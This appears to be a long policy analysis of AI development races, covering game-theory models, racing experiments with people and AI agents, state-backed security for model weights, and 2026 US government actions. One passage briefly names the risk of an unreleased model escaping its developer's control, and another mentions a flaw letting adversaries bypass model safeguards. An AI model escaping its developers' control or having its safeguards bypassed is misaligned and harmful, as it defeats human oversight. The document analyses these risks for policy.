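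Whether developers race depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they can't sustain a safe pace, because they do better by racing together than by holding back together. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing isn't stable, because each developer would rather slow down for a while than race forever, even if its rival never slows. Between these thresholds, either mutual restraint or racing can last, depending on which the developers expect from each other.

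With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety advancing at half the top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, each developer gets a payoff of 0.40 if both keep to the safe pace and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down while its rival always races gets 0.340, so neither developer will slow down unless it trusts the other to follow, even though both would prefer the safe pace.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger leads to more caution, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* danger hardly deters anyone. A likely reason is that Fudenberg and Koh tie the danger to the most capable AI model in existence, so a leader that pauses reduces its own risk, while in the other model the catastrophe threatens both sides whoever deploys. A field with one leader and one follower resembles the first case. A field of seven nearly equal developers is closer to the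 second, because if one pauses, six others remain at the frontier.

Fudenberg and Koh analyzed only two developers, but their treatment of hidden progress suggests that additional developers would make pacing harder. When developers see each other's progress only after a delay, one can race unnoticed during that delay. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, six months of secret racing produce a lead worth three months at full speed. In the middle range of danger, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could report progress before release. Each new developer would need such evaluators, and a single developer that escaped notice could restart the race.

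A trailing newcomer is less of a problem in this model than in Gan's, because the danger depends only on the leader's position. The follower can develop at full speed without adding to the danger until it catches up. If safety research is far behind, the leader may refuse to wait for it. If it is closer, the leader pauses, lets the newcomer catch up, and both then advance only as fast as safety research does.

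### Why competition might make developers more careful

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two companies that each choose whether to release an AI product now or test it privately first. A safe product earns money, and an unsafe one does damage for which the company is partly liable. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe. Because companies build AI in similar ways, a company that waits can also learn something about its own product from its rival's release.

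A hypothetical example illustrates both effects. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is unsafe, and that both products are safe or neither is. A safe product earns a total of 1 in each of two periods, an unsafe release costs 5, and private tests always reveal whether the technology is safe. A company that releases first keeps a larger share of the market later. The table gives one company's expected profit.

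| Share the first mover keeps | Both wait | It goes first alone | It waits, rival goes first | Both go first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

At 60%, each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does. At 80%, each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and earn 0.30 instead of the 0.40 they would have earned if both had waited. At 70%, each company's best choice is to copy its rival, so both may wait, or both may release early because each fears the other will.

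If private tests catch only half of unsafe products, each company earns just 0.15 when both wait. At 60%, one company then releases first and earns 0.28, while the other watches and earns 0.32. Choi and colleagues regard this as a distortion too, because the companies as a group may gain from more early release. But limiting early release can improve safety. When the possible harm to society is large enough, they find that it is usually best if neither company releases early.

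In Choi and colleagues' model, a harmful race is more likely when companies' technologies are more similar, because a company that expects its rival's product to be safe whenever its own is safe has more to gain by releasing first. This somewhat supports Corrigan's argument for a varied field of developers, since a subsidized newcomer with an unusual method might put less pressure on the others to release early. But the model covers only the release dates of two companies, and a developer can do much of the dangerous work before it releases anything.

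Developers can also compete to be the safest. Anthropic calls this a race to the top, in which a leading company shows that safety and commercial success go together, safety becomes a selling point, and rivals have to follow. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critique of the idea, concedes that competition brings some improvements. Customers complain when a model is unreliable or deceives them, companies hurry to fix it, and once one has a fix, the others need one too. In the model by Choi and colleagues, if both companies release early and only one product proves safe, its developer gets the whole market.

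Competition pushes developers to fix faults that customers notice, because dissatisfied customers can leave. But customers can't tell whether an unreleased model might escape its developer's control or whether a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights, and such failures may do their damage before customers can respond by leaving. Customers need only two good alternatives for this pressure to work, so a seventh adds little. The best safety argument for a new developer is that it might raise the standard, as Anthropic set out to do when it was new.

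### Experiments with people and with AI agents

Most of this rests on theory, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with people. Participants recruited online played in pairs as companies developing a technology. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

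Choosing Unsafe carried a delayed risk, because the winner could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had always chosen Unsafe therefore had a 90% chance of losing everything.

The results supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. People played Unsafe as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The main findings come from later exploratory analysis of the data, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

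The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. When the race was level and a player had last played Safe, the odds that they would play Unsafe next were 80 to 90% higher if their rival had just played Unsafe. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe instead rose slightly with the player's lead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that all of these are associations, because each move depends on everything both players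 did before.

The experiment never varied the number of rivals, so it can't show that a larger field is more dangerous. It might be, because players with more rivals would see more Unsafe moves to imitate. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of making an Unsafe move in a given round, a player with one rival sees such a move in 20% of rounds, and a player with four rivals sees at least one in 59%. It is unknown whether people copy one reckless rival out of four as readily as a single opponent. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everybody.

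Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) varied the number of players in *Humans Are More Diverse*, but used AI models instead of people. Seven models played versions of the same game, including races with three, four and five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices. Pham and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested.

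## How protection changes the incentive to race

A security subsidy can change how existing developers behave even if it brings in no new ones. It leaves them with more money and makes a lead harder to lose, but the security measures may slow their research. Rival states will also notice that spying has become harder and may change their plans.

### What developers do with the money they save

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked when cheaper computing makes competing developers more careful. In their model, each developer buys computing at a price per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance *p* and its safety *s* are

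*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing that go into performance and safety, and *A* and *B* are the developer's productivity at each. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with more computing. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the developers' total performance. *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance. A disaster harms every developer.

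When two identical developers pay the same price for computing, a lower price reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is less than α/β. Developers respond to the lower price by buying more computing for both safety and performance. If both amounts grow by a factor *c*, the extra safety work multiplies safety by *c*^α, while the extra performance divides it by *c*^(θβ).

For example, suppose α and β are both one half, and a developer that starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster quadruples its computing for both purposes. Its performance doubles, and its chance of avoiding disaster falls to 86% if θ is 1.5 or rises to 93% if θ is 0.5.

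Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues think a steep trade-off between performance and safety is probably more likely. But they also cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that as language models grew, helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates, which would favor cheaper computing.

A subsidy for only one of the two developers can raise or lower the chance of disaster. Unless θ is low, a modest price cut raises it, because performance again grows faster than safety. But as the subsidized developer's price approaches zero, its rival can no longer compete in practice. The subsidized developer then has no need to hurry, and spends its cheap computing on safety until the chance of disaster almost disappears. This reduction in risk depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that values more capable AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner,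 would keep trying to improve performance even without a serious rival.

Jensen and colleagues also modeled a half-price subsidy for developers of different strength. With a steep trade-off, subsidizing the stronger developer was safer than subsidizing the weaker one or both, but giving no subsidy was safest of all. Helping the weaker developer narrows the gap, which pushes both to cut corners, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Subsidizing the more careful developer usually improves safety if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, but it can lower safety if the two differ only somewhat. These patterns come from solving the model for many sets of values, not from mathematical proofs.

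The model covers the price of computing and doesn't let developers enter or leave, so applying its results to security is an inference. A subsidy for security costs that rise with computing works like a lower price of computing. A subsidy for a fixed security cost doesn't change what the next chip costs or earns, so a developer that can already raise all the money it wants has no reason to change its plans. A startup that is short of cash would spend the savings, presumably much as it spends the rest of its money.

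If security costs a few percent of a large developer's computing bill, as the lower estimates suggest, free security is a much smaller subsidy than the very large one that makes a single winner careful. Jensen and colleagues did not consider even a subsidy that halves the price extremely large. Only hosted secure compute could come close to the size needed, and a government would have to give it to one developer and not to its rivals.

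Help that makes development safer also leads developers to speed up. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. But the three racing developers respond by raising the share of their computing used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the gain is lost.

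### A safer prize is worth more

Protection also makes winning more valuable, because a winner whose weights stay secret keeps more of the prize. Suppose developers compete for a prize whose value falls from 100 to 40 if a thief copies the winner's weights. With a 50% chance of theft, the prize is worth 70 on average (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40). Cutting the chance of theft to 10% raises that to 94.

Economists often model such a race as a contest in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With *n* equal competitors, each ends up spending (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize's value, or two ninths when there are three.

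| Who has protection | Value of winning | Spending by each developer | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15.6 | 46.7 |
| All three | 94 | 20.9 | 62.7 |
| Only one | 94 for that one, 70 for the others | 23.3 by that one, 13.8 by the others | 51.0 |

Protecting all three developers raises spending by a third. The prize is worth 24 more, and the developers spend an extra 16 competing for it. If only one has protection, it spends more and its rivals spend less, because they are less likely to beat it. Some of the extra spending may go to safety, so it is not dangerous in itself. Whether the extra spending makes a disaster more likely depends on the same trade-off as in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

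The size of this effect depends on how much the developer itself loses in a theft. A foreign state might use stolen weights for military work or its own AI research and never compete for the developer's customers. If theft only reduces the prize from 100 to 90, the same protection raises the prize's expected value from 95 to 99, and each developer's spending from 21.1 to 22.0. Most of the harm from a breach falls on others, as Nevo noted in an essay for IFP, so protecting companies may do little to speed up the race.

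Gan's model gives a similar result. In it, developers hurry because of the gap between what a winner gets and what a loser keeps. Suppose Gan's figures describe a well-protected field, and that without protection the prize would be worth 70 instead of 94. An unprotected developer would then accept a month of delay if it cut the total hazard by at least 7.2 percentage points, while a protected developer would need a cut of at least 8.3 points. Protection therefore makes developers race somewhat harder. But if theft would shrink the losers' businesses in the same proportion as the winner's, protection wouldn't change this threshold.

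Protection could also intensify the race by stopping leaks between domestic rivals. Leaks through hiring and conversation work like slow, partial publication, and full publication ends the race in Gan's model. If state-backed security stops these leaks, each discovery gives its owner a longer head start and its rivals more reason to hurry. This applies mostly to the protection of methods and know-how, since American developers presumably don't get one another's weights even without a subsidy.

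### How security slows research

Nobody seems to have measured how much strong security slows AI research. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used a 10% slowdown as an example. A single company that accepted it could fall behind its rivals, but Aschenbrenner argued that the United States would be much better off working at 90% of full speed and keeping its lead than losing that lead to theft. The blog AI Lab Watch, which follows the safety practices of AI companies, similarly explains that they have failed to plan for Level 5 security because a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive.

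If one developer works 10% more slowly for a year, it falls 1.2 months behind where it would have been. Under Gan's estimate of how much arriving early helps, this delay lowers its odds of beating a given rival by about 9%. A leading developer might therefore turn down free protection that slows its work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the more value people expect from being first, the more serious any impediment to progress will seem to them.

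Government money can't make up for research time lost to security measures, but early planning could reduce the loss. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to demand a security crackdown eventually, and thought that imposing extreme security suddenly would slow research much more than tightening it step by step. AI Lab Watch suggests starting with the work that AI won't be able to speed up later. Thiergart and colleagues want standards for AI data centers that are "productivity-optimised" and easy to update.

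A government could also impose the same restrictions on everyone, so that no developer falls behind its domestic rivals. This might slow the whole race slightly, like a mild version of a common rule. In Gan's scenario, a 10% loss of research speed for all three developers would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to only about 19.2, because their computing power keeps growing in the meantime. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72%, provided that safety research did not slow down too.

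But the developers could make up the lost speed by using more computing. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing used for capability research from 50% to 62% is enough, and developers would do it because they lose nothing by taking computing away from customers. Real developers need the revenue, so they would probably make up only part of the lost speed. Security restrictions are therefore not a dependable way to slow a race.

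### What a secure lead is worth

Between countries, the argument for protection is that a state can be more careful if its lead can't be stolen. Forethought argued that the larger the American lead over China, the less reason the United States has to race, and that the chance of theft reduces the effective lead, meaning the lead American decision-makers can count on. It concluded that speeding up American development could reduce racing if the extra lead allows a slower pace later, when the models are most dangerous.

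In August 2026 IFP estimated the American lead at about eight months and warned that theft could quickly erase it. The table combines that estimate with invented probabilities of theft over a year, and assumes that a theft erases the entire lead.

| Situation | Lead if nobody steals the weights | Chance of theft | Effective lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 8 months | 50% | 4.0 months |
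| Protection that doesn't slow research | 8 months | 10% | 7.2 months |
| Protection that slows research by 10% for a year | 6.8 months | 10% | 6.1 months |
| Protection that slows research by 30% for a year | 4.4 months | 10% | 4.0 months |

With these numbers, protection is worth having unless it slows research by about 30% or more. If the chance of theft without added protection is only 20%, the effective lead without it is 6.4 months, and a slowdown of just over 7% cancels the benefit.

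Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much the extra months could reduce risk. If all three developers used a four-month lead to lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 22, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 66%. Using 7.2 months would lower it to about 59%. These figures are interpolated from Gan's published results and depend on the scenario's high starting risk.

An average lead of four months can be misleading, because the actual lead is either eight months or zero, and the leader may not know which. A leader that suspects a rival already has a copy may not dare to slow down at all. The average therefore understates the value of protection that the leader can trust. Aschenbrenner considered theft most dangerous when a model is about to automate AI research. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months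 would leave none.

The benefit depends on whether protection can work against China. According to an unnamed security expert quoted in *Situational Awareness*, China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private security effort if it made the theft its top priority, and only something close to a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls security that would stop a superpower implausible and proposes defending against terrorists and insiders instead. If that is right, a subsidy would do little to protect the effective lead over China, though it could still keep weights away from weaker thieves.

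Protecting model weights would not fully secure a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that operations less ambitious than stealing weights might erase a substantial part of a leader's advantage. The paper treats the danger of theft as one reason to expect less from winning an AI race. Protection would weaken this reason for restraint, for governments as well as companies, because a lead that lasts is more worth racing for.

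### How a rival state might respond

The effective-lead argument assumes that the rival's pace stays the same. Forethought warned that the rival might speed up, though it was discussing a merger of all Western projects, not protection for several of them. A merger might prompt China to centralize its own development and move faster, which could leave the American lead no larger or even shrink it. China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most cutting-edge chips are made. Having the NSA protect private AI companies would send China a similar but weaker signal than a merger would.

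How much faster China could go depends largely on chips. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China can use, and China couldn't close that gap quickly even if Beijing were alarmed. China could still merge its developers so that the best of them could use everyone's chips. It might also rely more on buying access to American chips through foreign cloud companies. The White House has said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model that way.

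Effective protection could also push China toward more aggressive methods. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to be a "fast follower", letting American companies work out how to build the technology and then putting it to better use. Under that strategy, espionage would be a priority and attacks on American AI would be counterproductive. If the United States made espionage very hard, China would have to do without American advances, develop its own or interfere with the American effort. Mueller's main concern is preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress by sabotage, cyberattack, assassination or missile strikes. A state that expects a decisive defeat may be tempted to attack first, as Japan was in 1941.

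Governments can try to deter such an attack by hardening the targets, threatening retaliation or reassuring the rival, but Mueller notes that they can't maximize both protection and reassurance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack, so that China need not fear that the United States will pull far ahead. However, a state can guard model weights on an isolated network without adding air defenses, so it could block theft and still leave a rival some means of disabling the data center.

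Mueller also finds that most measures to protect AI development give a state little offensive power, so they shouldn't make others feel much less secure. But Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, because uncertainty leads to miscalculation. Closed facilities and staff who can't discuss their work would add to that uncertainty. Kreps concludes that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees and sees the speed itself as the danger, since companies already cut corners to keep up.

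Simulation games offer some evidence about how people behave in such a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. Thefts sometimes succeeded even after companies and governments had pooled their cyber power for defense. A theft in the final turn could change the race abruptly and often destabilized it. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader.

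These results support both sides of the argument about protection. Both weak security and the prospect of a rival winning led to sudden upsets. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilizing than a build-up of conventional forces, perhaps because players could do it in secret. This is limited evidence about security subsidies, because a team's cyber power in the game served for both attack and defense, while fences, vetting and isolated networks only defend.

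The evidence is also informal. The three people who ran the games helped design them and are among the paper's authors. They filled in the reporting form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players already worried about AI risk, and dice decided some outcomes. The games show which moves informed people considered plausible, but not how often governments would make them.

### Whether leaders use a lead to slow down

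A secure lead makes caution possible but doesn't guarantee it. IFP thinks better chip controls and action against distillation might extend the US lead to more than two years. It expects that a larger lead would make it easier for the US government and American companies to justify more risk management, and that companies could then move computing power from automated research to safety, security and commercial use. These are predictions about how the government and companies would use the extra time.

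One obstacle is that domestic competition limits how much of a national lead any one company can use. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China, and the leading American developer is one month ahead of the next. If that developer uses four months of the national lead for safety work, it falls three months behind its domestic rival. State-grade protection against Chinese spies wouldn't prevent this. The developers could use the national lead only by slowing down together, under a common rule or an agreement they trusted.

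The political arguments for protection may also make it harder to slow down. Forethought noted that a government that merges its AI projects in order to beat China may find it harder to pause later, even with a larger lead. Supporters of security subsidies often argue on similar grounds. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues for government help with threat intelligence, guidance and security services so that the United States can keep or widen its lead, but it doesn't propose using any of that lead for caution.

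So far, the American lead has not slowed AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the September White House accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Companies and their staff have shown more interest in slowing down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They didn't suggest that the American lead was large enough for the country to slow down alone. IFP's version of pacing would limit only the riskiest automated research, and only once it crossed set thresholds, so progress could still be much faster than now.

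There is little evidence about how people use a lead. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gave only weak signs that players in the lead chose more safely. Winners tended to choose the unsafe option more often than losers, so the players in a position to slow down had often got there by taking risks. In games of Intelligence Rising, companies close to the most advanced AI tended to ignore safety until the very end or to press governments to pay for it. Players rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement.

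## How governments choose which developers to protect

A government that offers state-grade security will have fewer staff vetters, mock attackers and secure sites than developers could use, so it has to choose which developers get them. That choice affects which model weights are safe from theft and how much power officials gain over the industry.

### Why protection is scarce

More money doesn't quickly produce the experts this work needs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) looks at how the US government could bring in technical experts during an AI emergency. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, and the government pays far less than private companies. Emergency work will often require clearances that only US citizens can get, which rules out many frontier researchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced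 AI Reliability and Security* puts the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. CAISI doesn't protect developers' model weights, but a program that did would hire from the same small group of experts.

Nevo proposes that government teams attack important AI systems every quarter, which could quickly use up the government's capacity. Suppose the government has three such teams, and each attack takes two months to plan, carry out and write up. The teams can then manage 18 attacks a year, enough for quarterly attacks on four developers. If there are seven developers, either each gets two or three attacks a year, or four get quarterly attacks and three get none.

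The shortage limits vetting and hosting but hardly affects intelligence warnings. Vetting takes more work as a company's staff grows, so an office that can screen 3,000 people a year could serve one large developer with 3,000 sensitive staff or ten startups with 300 each. A hosted site has a fixed amount of space and power, so a tenant that fills it leaves no room for others.

If officials set no rule for choosing which developers to protect, companies with lobbyists, lawyers and employees with security clearances will probably get protection first.

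### Four eligibility rules

A government could open the program to every applicant, to developers above some level of capability, to its own suppliers, or to a single firm or project.

| Rule | Whom it admits | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Any applicant | Every developer that asks | Nobody at first, then whoever applies after the places run out |
| Capability threshold | Developers whose models pass a test of ability | Newcomers still training their first strong model |
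| Government contracts | Companies that sell to the state | Companies with only private customers, or in a dispute with the state |
| One firm or joint project | The chosen firm, or the staff who join the project | Every other developer |

Opening the program to any applicant would help competition the most. But a company secretly controlled by a foreign intelligence service could also apply, to learn how American defenses work or to get space in the same building as a leading developer. Officials would have to investigate applicants before admitting them, which would take up the time of scarce investigators. Open admission is also the most likely rule to increase the number of companies holding model weights, as public money increased the number of high-containment laboratories.

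A capability threshold directs protection toward weights that are worth stealing. Governments could reasonably set it at the level of the best current open-weight model. But a newcomer would have to train a strong model before qualifying, so protection that takes years to build would arrive too late. Officials could provisionally admit a developer that has the chips and money for a training run that should cross the threshold, though they would then have to base the decision on the developer's plans.

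The choice of test also affects which developers are protected. A test of hacking ability would miss a model that is poor at hacking but very good at AI research, which a foreign state would also want.

Protecting government suppliers is the easiest rule to justify, since the state would be guarding systems it relies on, and procurement offices already investigate suppliers. But this rule ties protection to unrelated disputes. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of frontier models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI. If only suppliers were protected, a similar dispute could leave one of the world's leading developers without protection, even though foreign spies would be as interested in its model weights as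 before.

A government could concentrate its security effort on a single firm or joint project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from the claim that frontier AI research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party, and discusses the ownership, funding and chain of command of such a project. The other developers would still hold frontier weights, though. In the earlier example of three holders with a 20% yearly risk each, halving everyone's risk cut the chance of at least one theft to 27%. If the state instead reduces one holder's risk to 2%, the chance is still 37%, because the other two still face a 20% risk each. It falls to 2% only if the others delete their weights or hand them over, and a government would need much more than a subsidy to make them do so.

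### What current proposals offer small developers

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security on November 30, 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If they are right, a developer's ability to pay shouldn't determine how well it guards its weights, which is the strongest argument a small company could make for help. But the responsibility covers only frontier developers, so a startup would benefit only once officials count it as one. The president would carry out the article's eight measures, so a later president could drop them or apply them to different companies.

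Other proposals define the recipients by what they hold or by name. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnership to frontier developers, data centers and other infrastructure that houses frontier weights, to detect and analyze threats on a voluntary basis. This would cover any holder of frontier weights, whatever its size. IFP wants the NSA and CISA to share software auditing methods with frontier AI companies and "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. A small developer that rents its computers from a hyperscaler would benefit indirectly.

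RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest set of options. It describes and rates four approaches for AI, based on a study of seven American systems for enforcing security rules and interviews with experts in government and industry.

| Approach | Developers it covers | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards, enforced by a new institute in the Commerce Department | All developers of high-risk models | High, and able to defend against states | Heaviest |
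| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Those that want federal business | Medium | Varies with the sensitivity of the use |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Those that choose to join | Medium to low | Light, since developers help write the rules |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Those that choose to work with the government | Low | None imposed |

None of the four is a subsidy program, but two include some of the help that subsidy supporters want. The voluntary approach would widen developers' access to the government's penetration testing (authorized mock attacks) and staff vetting, and to intelligence and shared standards. It would help only companies that engage with the government, and large companies have more staff to do so. Under the legal standards, independent government testers would attack every covered developer's systems, so a small covered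 developer would get expert testing without having to ask, but no money to fix any flaws found.

Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms, and one of their two guiding principles is proportionality, which means matching requirements to a company's risk and its capacity to meet them. This works well for a small company with a harmless model, but it gives no clear answer for one with a frontier model, whose risk justifies the strictest rules and whose capacity justifies lenient ones. Subsidized security would be one solution, since it raises the company's capacity without lowering the standard, but the four approaches don't include it for small firms in particular.

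### How Washington used its discretion in 2026

The US government has not offered developers subsidized security under any public eligibility rule. In 2026, it decided when companies could release frontier models and to whom. Those decisions about market access are evidence of how officials use discretion, but not of what a security subsidy would do.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump issued on June 2, directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help the government choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the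 order bars reading these provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing.

The order contains almost nothing on protecting developers' model weights. Its stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft, but its specific offers of cybersecurity help are for government systems and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

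The Information reported that Reflection AI, a smaller American startup, attended a White House briefing on the plan with OpenAI and Anthropic before Trump signed the order. At that stage, companies would have shared their models up to 90 days ahead.

The government soon went beyond the voluntary process. On June 12, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. RUSI describes a disagreement over a flaw that might let adversaries bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from the rest, so it cut off all its customers. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the Commerce Department apparently acted on a tip from another company, before the classified test could have been in use. The executive order had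 given the department only a consultative role in that test.

The two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, but only for those models, which left other developers facing the same threat (Khawam and Schnabel 2026, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*). Khawam and Schnabel propose vetting staff according to risk, so that American developers can keep recruiting abroad. A protection program would also have to decide how to vet staff, because a rule that only citizens may work on protected models would shut out developers that depend on foreign researchers.

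On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center, a think tank that opposes much of what the administration does, describes the sequence as licensing without a law. According to the same article, the administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary testing in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Conner also wrote the center's article, so the two are not independent judgments.

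The companies that signed the September accord on internal controls and audits took on duties and got no protection in exchange, so the list of signatories is not an eligibility rule. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories, leaving out Reflection AI and Microsoft, which also develops frontier models. A government looking for a ready-made list of developers to protect might still be tempted to use this one.

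NSPM-11, a less noticed memorandum that Trump issued on June 5, comes closer to security support. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the NSA to work with industry to make data centers and advanced AI more secure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this could include shared information, joint testing and research, and technical support. Its summary mentions no rule for choosing the companies. The report also warns that collecting sensitive details about many developers' models in federal systems could attract attackers. The same risk would apply to any office that vetted and tested the whole field.

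The NSA decides which models are covered and would be an obvious supplier of protection, so it could hold both kinds of power. A developer that depended on the agency for mock attacks and secure facilities would find it harder to refuse a request to delay a release.

### South Korea's public contest

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry openly chose five of the 15 groups that had applied to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The groups were led by the internet company Naver's cloud division, the telecom operator SK Telecom, LG's AI research arm, NC AI, which belongs to a game company, and the startup Upstage. The program offered AI chips, training data and help with recruiting. The ministry planned to review the groups about every six months and narrow them to two by 2027.

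In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver and NC AI. Naver is the country's largest internet company, but its entry reused part of a model by China's Alibaba, and the ministry decided that it failed the requirement to build the technology independently. That left three groups, fewer than planned, so the ministry opened another place and in February gave it to a second startup, Motif Technologies.

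The subsidy was mainly for computing, not security. The groups put their first models online for anyone to download, so there were few secret weights to protect. But the contest shows that a state can pick a field by published criteria and drop a powerful company that fails them. It also shows that officials keep considerable discretion in an open process, since the ministry had to judge how much borrowed technology was too much and added a place after announcing the results.

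### Favorites, rivals and concentrated power

A government that protects only some developers gives them advantages beyond security. Customers and investors may take the choice as a sign of quality, and the state has a reason to keep a company in business after spending heavily to guard it. RUSI makes a similar point about early access to models, where trusted-partner status may be worth more to a company than the trouble it causes and can create a lasting barrier against competitors. A newcomer would then need both better technology than the incumbents and somebody in government to vouch for it.

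A government could favor developers for their loyalty rather than their merit. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could restrict one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. This abuse is hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, raised a broader legal objection that the June order rests on wide executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. If a competitor's tip did lead to the action against Anthropic, companies may learn to use the government against one another.

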